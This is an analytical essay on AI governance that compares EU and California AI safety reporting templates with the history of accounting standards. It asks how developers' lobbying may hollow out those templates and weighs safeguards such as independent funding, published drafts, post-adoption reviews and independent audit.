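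*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright, which went to developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, so the figure doesn't show that the AI Office questioned all of them about safety. For some companies, the request was a way to obtain a document they should already have published.

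Only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with others for months. A company's absence from the list is therefore not a sign that its reports were good. She didn't name the recipients, but she described four subjects:

| Subject of the questions | Nearest item in the Model Report | What a substantive answer might contain |
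|---|---|---|
| Preventing people or AI systems from stealing a model | Safety and security measures | Who can copy the weights; results of attempted break-ins |
| Access for outside evaluators | Reports from independent evaluators | Which version they tested, for how long and with which safeguards off |
| What happens to safety advice from outside | Outsiders' part in the decision to release | Each recommendation, whether the developer accepted it, and why |
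| Monitoring use after release | How people use the model | Share of use monitored; number of serious cases found |

The questions in the last column are suggestions, not the AI Office's wording. Three of the four subjects overlap heavily with the Model Report, so officials can use the questions on those three mainly to ask how a stated policy works in practice. The question about outside advice goes further, because a developer could attach an evaluator's critical review to its report without saying how it responded.

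In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

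The requests Virkkunen described in October covered nearly the same subjects as those in August, so she may have meant the August requests rather than a second round. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting, connects the requests to the two companies' incidents over the summer.

The November follow-up questions were clearly different. The Commission asked what each company had changed since its incidents, which in effect applied the third check. If a company's risk assessment reads the same after a break-in as before, officials can ask why.

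### Reports that only a regulator can read

Outsiders can apply the four checks only to text they can see:

| Document | Who can read it | Checks an outsider can make |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary (EU) | Anyone | All four |
| Safety framework and release report (California) | Anyone, except for blacked-out parts | All four, on the visible text |
| Model Report (EU) | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | None on the full report |
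| Incident reports (EU and California) | Officials | Whether the report came before the news, if its date is known |

Even the last of these checks can fail. In the German wiki case, news organisations gave conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI had filed a report. Share prices are no help either, because investors don't see the Model Reports.

The AI Office is in a much better position because it can compare competing developers' reports, compare each update with the previous version, and check both against the incidents it knows about. But outsiders have to trust that it does this and that it objects when it finds boilerplate. Many of those objections may also stay private, because the AI Office prefers informal dialogue. In the US, by contrast, researchers could quote the SEC's complaint about Eagle Materials and read the text it concerned.

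#### Does confidentiality make developers more candid?

Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that public reports will contain less. Accounting evidence partly supports this. Companies that spent heavily on research, which have more secrets to protect, wrote less specific risk sections. Hope and colleagues found no clear market reaction when these companies did include details, and found one only among companies that spent less on research. One possible reason is that research-heavy companies publish only the details that matter least. AI developers also spend heavily on research, so their public reports may have the same problem.

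Confidentiality removes the fear that a rival will read the report and reduces the risk that an attacker will, but the AI Office can still fine the developer or restrict its model. A company that found a serious weakness just before release would therefore still have a reason to describe it mildly. The insufficient documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after their incidents suggest that confidential reports could also fall short.

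Publication also puts pressure on developers that private reporting does not. The companies Nelson and Pritchard studied wrote better risk sections when they were more likely to be sued, and investors can't sue over a passage they never see. Confidential reporting probably draws out more technical detail, such as how an attack worked, but there is less reason to expect it to make developers more honest about whether they should have released the model.

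The AI Office could test whether confidentiality leads developers to disclose more by comparing a developer's full Model Report with its public summary. Failed tests and doubts that appear only in the full report would show that the regulator learned something useful through confidentiality, although the public summary may then be misleading. If both documents contain the same general statements, the developer has withheld the details from the regulator too.

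## How far the accounting record carries over and which safeguards it supports

Reporting rules for AI are too new to show whether a template keeps its content over ten or twenty years. Accounting standards have that history, but applying it to AI depends on three premises:

- AI developers have the same reasons to weaken a template as other companies have to weaken an accounting standard.
- They can use the same channels: comment letters, committee seats, money and politicians.
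- In accounting, companies used these channels to obtain softer standards.

If all three are true, AI templates will probably soften too.

### Does the argument hold?

The premise about incentives applies well to AI reporting. A reporting field burdens a few developers heavily and helps many other people a little, as in Sutton's model of lobbying. Developers also disagree much as accounting research would predict. Anthropic, which already published a good deal, supported California's SB 53, while several trade associations opposed it.

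Developers also have at least as many channels of influence as listed companies. They can refuse to sign the EU Code, whereas a listed company can't opt out of an accounting standard. Those that sign meet the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a developer considers going further because a competitor has released a possibly unsafe system. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Somebody will have to decide what counts as exceptional, so the taskforce could become as important as the small committees that interpret accounting standards.

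The weakest premise is that lobbying softened the standards. The FASB retreated on stock options in 1994 but ten years later required companies to deduct their cost from earnings, and Kabir reviewed 75 studies and found no group that had systematically captured the IASB. The accounting record therefore supports a narrower prediction, that companies will often fail to stop a template but win concessions on its precision, its timing and who may read it, especially when they can make a credible threat. The EU Code and SB 53 both fit this pattern, but they are only two cases, both from the same year.

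These cases are direct evidence that developers lobby over templates and sometimes succeed. The comparison with accounting is now more useful for judging safeguards, because accounting standard setters have tried several that AI regulators have not.

### An early use of the comparison

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers publish regular reports in a standard format. They based the idea mainly on social media companies' reports about content removal and government requests, and also drew on US financial reporting. Rishi Bommasani later helped lead the drafting of the Code's transparency chapter.

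The lesson drawn from finance is that governments impose reporting rules after a scandal. The United States created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash, and a board to oversee auditors in 2002, after Enron. This pattern explains where reporting rules come from, but not what companies do to them afterwards.

Bommasani and colleagues' criticism of social media reports is more relevant to hollowing out. Platforms chose what to report and how to measure it, and rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted someone other than the developer to specify what AI reports contain. They compared their 100 proposed items with six government policies as they stood in February 2024. The EU's AI Act covered 30 items, more than any other policy, and 57 items appeared in none of the six. Many of the 100 concern matters such as labour conditions,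 so omitting an item does not always reduce safety.

A prescribed figure can reveal more than a narrative answer. EU law, for example, now requires large platforms to report their moderation staff by language. The social network X reported more than 2,000 moderators for English and at most two for each of several languages, including Polish and Dutch. In a narrative answer, X could have written only that it moderates content in many languages.

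### What is different about AI

An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can refuse to buy its shares, which gives the company a reason to want credible accounts. The people an AI accident might harm are scattered, and most of them buy nothing from the developer whose report they would need, so hollowing out is more likely than in accounting. Even investors, who have money at stake, seldom write to the FASB.

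Drug regulation may be a better guide here. Doctors and patients can report side effects directly to the US Food and Drug Administration, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a similar system could complement developers' reports. It would let scattered people supply information that doesn't depend on how a developer fills in its form.

Accounts also have a common unit, money, and auditors check them. Safety evidence has no common unit, and few rules require an audit. For example, when Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known test, Gemini reasoned step by step and had 32 attempts at each question, while GPT-4's score came from a standard prompt with five worked examples. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* notes that research on evaluations and metrics is still under way, and *Open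 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds most documentation frameworks poorly adapted to specific domains. A vague answer is harder to challenge without a common unit, which also makes hollowing out more likely.

For the same reason, the closest accounting equivalent of a Model Report is the risk factors section, not the balance sheet. Risk factors sections grew longer and more generic over the years.

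The concentration of expertise in a few companies makes hollowing out more likely while the template is being drafted, but less likely once developers start to file. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about five to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each of these companies has enough at stake to lobby alone during drafting, and few people outside them have trained a model of the kind the chapter covers. Once the reports arrive, however, officials can read 15 of them closely and compare them.

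The chairs warned that this advantage might not last. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested the Commission could raise it. A developer just above the threshold would also want it raised, so raising it would not by itself be evidence of capture.

Disclosure in AI can also help attackers, whom companies seldom worry about when they publish accounts; their usual concerns are rivals and lawsuits. This danger makes it more likely that reporting templates will be hollowed out, because it gives developers a respectable reason to withhold almost anything about a model's abilities. Confidential filing removes much of that reason, but the public still can't check what developers report.

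Finally, models change faster than standards. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that legislators passed the AI Act before AI agents were widely used, and that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. A template field can therefore become less useful without any lobbying, which makes hollowing out more likely. Frequent revision could fix this, but each revision gives developers another chance to weaken the text. It also gives other people a chance to recover what they lost, as with Illinois's audits.

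Most of these differences make an AI template easier to weaken than an accounting standard, so a safeguard that barely worked in accounting is unlikely to be enough for AI.

### Independent funding

Shields and colleagues found that companies that helped fund the IASB had more success with some of their objections. The FASB's compulsory levy removes that source of influence, so the accounting record is moderate evidence for independent funding.

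Developers don't fund the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Its more immediate problem is a shortage of specialists, because officials who lack expertise have to ask developers what a template field means. In July 2025 the Code's safety chairs called for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They also urged the Office to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits directly from leading developers and pays technical staff much more than governments usually do. A year later the Office's enforcement unit had 36 people.

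A levy on AI developers could pay for more staff, but very few companies would pay it. If 100 staff cost €150,000 each a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay €1.5 million a year. If one of them left the EU market, the regulator would lose a tenth of this funding, which could make officials reluctant to upset any developer. Spreading the levy over more companies, such as large downstream providers, would reduce that risk. No form of funding would stop politicians from threatening the regulator, as members of Congress did to the SEC in 2000.

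### Paid seats for users

Paying the users of a template to help write it would address the cost of lobbying, the obstacle that British investment firms mentioned most often. But the accounting studies don't show that paid seats change the final text, so the evidence for this safeguard is weak. The EU already gives grants to four organisations that follow standards work, including the work of JTC 21, but none of them can vote on the drafts.

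It is also less obvious who the users are in AI than in accounting. The main reader of a Model Report is the AI Office. Downstream providers rely on other fields, and national authorities need figures precise enough to check. Outside evaluators know which details would let them repeat a test. It would make sense to give each group a paid seat when drafters discuss the fields it uses.

The people a future accident would harm can't choose a representative, so an official would have to choose one for them. The main objection to paid seats is that the official might pick someone agreeable. Fixed terms would help, because a representative would not lose the seat for criticising the draft.

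### Publishing the record

A current IASB project shows what outsiders can learn from a published record. In March 2024 the board proposed new disclosures to help investors judge whether a company's purchase of another business had worked. The table follows these proposals through the IASB's *Updating the package of performance and expected synergy information* (2026), a staff paper for the board's July meeting. "Synergies" are the savings or extra sales a buyer expects from combining two businesses.

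| | March 2024 draft | Staff package, May 2026 | Staff suggestion, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets for the deal | Yes | Only targets expressed in money | No |
| Expected synergies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actual performance | Yes | Only against targets expressed in money | Yes |
| Deals for which companies report performance | Those above set thresholds | Those above set thresholds | All material deals whose performance senior managers review |
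| Exemption for sensitive information | Yes | Yes, with a legal ground added | No |

According to the paper, staff proposed the cuts because some respondents said that auditors would have to verify whether targets were reasonable, and others feared that disclosure would help competitors or lead to lawsuits. In May, seven of the 13 board members thought the benefits of the package justified its costs. The other six disagreed, partly because the concessions had made the information less useful and the rules more complicated. The board discussed the subject again on 23 September without making a decision, according to the IASB's *Goodwill and Impairment*.

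Suppose a company expects a purchase to add €50 million a year to its profit, but it adds only €20 million. A reader who doesn't know the target sees a gain of €20 million and can't tell that the deal fell well short. An AI template would leave out the same kind of information if it required developers to report a model's test score but not the danger threshold they had set beforehand.

This record doesn't show which company persuaded the staff, but investors can see what they stand to lose while the board is still deciding. Participants in the Code had much less information. The European Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, yet the public saw no draft between March 2025 and the final text in July. Publishing late drafts would have been the most useful step, because other participants could then have responded to the last round of requests.

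The accounting record strongly supports publication as a way to trace influence, but not as a way to prevent it. The FASB retreated on stock options in public view. Publication may also push companies towards private conversations. Disclosure rules therefore have to cover meetings, including those of the signatory taskforce, as well as letters. CADE's account of the July meeting lists the subjects discussed but does not link any position to a company.

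The Commission has resisted publishing drafts and minutes from JTC 21, and the Ombudsman did not find maladministration. Regulators would therefore probably have to adopt a disclosure rule by choice or under a new law. They could still black out comments that describe an attack.

### A written reason for each deleted field

This safeguard takes little effort, and standard setters already use much of it. FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023) underlines every added word, strikes out every deleted one, and gives 33 pages of background and reasons for 34 pages of amendments. The IASB's staff openly accept that investors would have less context without the targets.

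The Code also requires something similar of developers. When they update a safety framework or Model Report, they must include a dated, numbered changelog explaining how and why the document changed. The drafters gave reasons for some of their changes in December 2024, but the final safety chapter has no such notes. If they had followed their own rule for developers, outsiders would know why the drafters removed illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks.

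The main objection is that the reasons may turn into boilerplate, with drafters writing "simplification" beside every deletion. To prevent this, a regulator could require each entry to name the decision the field would have informed, the people who asked for its removal and any milder change the drafters rejected. This would take only a few lines when there was a good reason for the deletion, and drafters who had given in to pressure would have to admit it or write something others could later show to be false.

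### Reviews after adoption

The IASB reviews each new standard or major amendment, normally two years after it becomes mandatory. According to IAS Plus' *Post-implementation review*, these reviews are meant to re-examine the issues that were contentious during drafting and consider any unexpected costs or problems.

Some reviews have led to changes in a standard, and others have not. After a review of its rules on acquisitions, the IASB (2018) amended the definition of a business. The definition matters because a company records goodwill only when it buys a business rather than a group of assets. In its review of the lease standard, however, the IASB tentatively decided in early 2026 to take no action on the disclosure requirements, according to RSM's *Documents issued during the quarter ended 31 March 2026*.

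The FASB's review of segment reporting is the most useful example for AI. A segment is a part of a company, such as a product line or a region, whose results the company reports separately. The 2012 review found that investors were generally satisfied, though about a third of those surveyed were somewhat dissatisfied. Many investors asked for more detail in 2016, and the board began a project the next year. A November 2023 rule requires companies to disclose each segment's significant expenses if they regularly give those figures to the chief operating decision maker, the person or group that divides resources between segments. The rule also covers figures that are easy to compute from the information the decision maker regularly receives, so a company can't avoid disclosure by leaving the final calculation out of its internal reports.

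Bloomberg Law's *Business Line Reporting Revamp Leaves Investors Wanting More* reports that companies have broad discretion over how to divide themselves into segments, and that a third of public companies report only one. The new rule applies to single-segment companies too, but it doesn't make them split up their results.

The segment rule is also relevant to a requirement that the Code's drafters dropped, that a Model Report match the document on which the developer based its own decision. The FASB instead strengthened a similar link between what managers see and what outsiders get. Companies might respond by changing what they show their managers, but the FASB requires a company that discloses no expense categories to explain what expense information its decision maker uses. An AI template could likewise ask which documents executives saw before they approved a release.

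Reviews would fit AI better if they were faster. Eleven years passed between the FASB's review and its new rule. The IASB finished reviewing its acquisition standard in 2015 and was still debating some of the resulting disclosures in September 2026. A field in an AI reporting template could be obsolete long before such a process ended.

The European Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process. The first review is due by July 2027, counting from publication. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations on reviewing the safety chapter. In July 2025 the chairs again advised holding regular reviews with independent experts, and thought these reviews could be less thorough than the original drafting. The Commission's commitment applies to the Code, so a harmonised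 standard that replaced it would need its own review date.

The law itself is on a slower schedule. In May 2026, the Commission published a first review of the AI Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* gives August 2029 as the deadline for the report on the Act as a whole.

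The main objection is that companies can use a review to reopen a settled argument. The two official purposes of the IASB's reviews, to examine contentious issues and unexpected costs, could encourage this, because companies know their costs in detail and users may not know what information they are missing. A record of the decisions that each template field has informed would help, because the AI Office could compile it from its own files without relying on developers.

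### Independent audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats financial auditing as both an example to follow and a warning. It compares the system card that a developer publishes with a model to a company's financial statements, and safety and security measures to internal controls. The collapses of Enron and the payments company Wirecard show how dependence on a few large clients can distort an auditor's incentives. If only five to 15 developers need an audit, every firm that specialises in the work will depend on a few clients.

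The accounting record therefore supports audit only with protections for the auditor's independence. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditor who relied on a developer's fees would struggle to meet that standard, so the regulator might have to choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund. Auditors would also need control over their findings. The Code has a useful rule for outside evaluators who test a model after release, which normally bars the developer from delaying or blocking publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

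Access is just as important. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) deals with a company's own auditors, but outside auditors would face the same problem. An auditor needs a minimum level of access to give reasonable assurance, and can offer only limited assurance below it. With too little access, an auditor may be able to say what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. But full access to the most sensitive material increases the risk of a leak. Any audit report should therefore state how much the auditor saw. Otherwise, readers may think the auditor examined the model when the auditor only reviewed paperwork.

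An audit requirement could also lead to a shorter template. The IASB's respondents objected to targets partly because auditors would have to verify them. A developer could use the same argument against a field on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can verify well. It would be better to keep such a field and mark it as unaudited. In May 2026 the IASB's staff suggested something similar, a statement that the targets reflect management's expectations. Illinois's audits, due from 2028, may show whether AI developers object to fields because auditors would have to verify them.

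### Power to update fields

The FASB and the IASB can change a standard without a new law. This allowed the FASB to return to stock options in 2003 and add segment expenses 20 years later. EU officials have some of the same freedom. According to Kennedys, the Commission's power to update certain parts of the AI Act lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and continues after that unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes an extension. The Commission published the incident template for models with systemic risk in November 2025 without going back to legislators.

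AI regulators need the power to change reporting templates quickly more than accounting standard-setters do, because models change so fast. But the IASB's rushed change for banks in October 2008 is a serious objection to giving them that power, since they could use it to delete fields as well as add them.

One safeguard is to make it easier to add a field to the template than to delete one. The AI Office could add a field immediately after a new kind of incident, but the field would expire after a year unless a public consultation supported it. Deleting a field would always require consultation first. The Code's safety chairs proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately, though only in very rare cases.

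Developers could fairly object that sudden changes are expensive and sometimes impossible to comply with, because a company can't report data from logs it didn't keep. Regulators should therefore limit an emergency field to information that developers already hold, and set a later date for anything they have to start recording.
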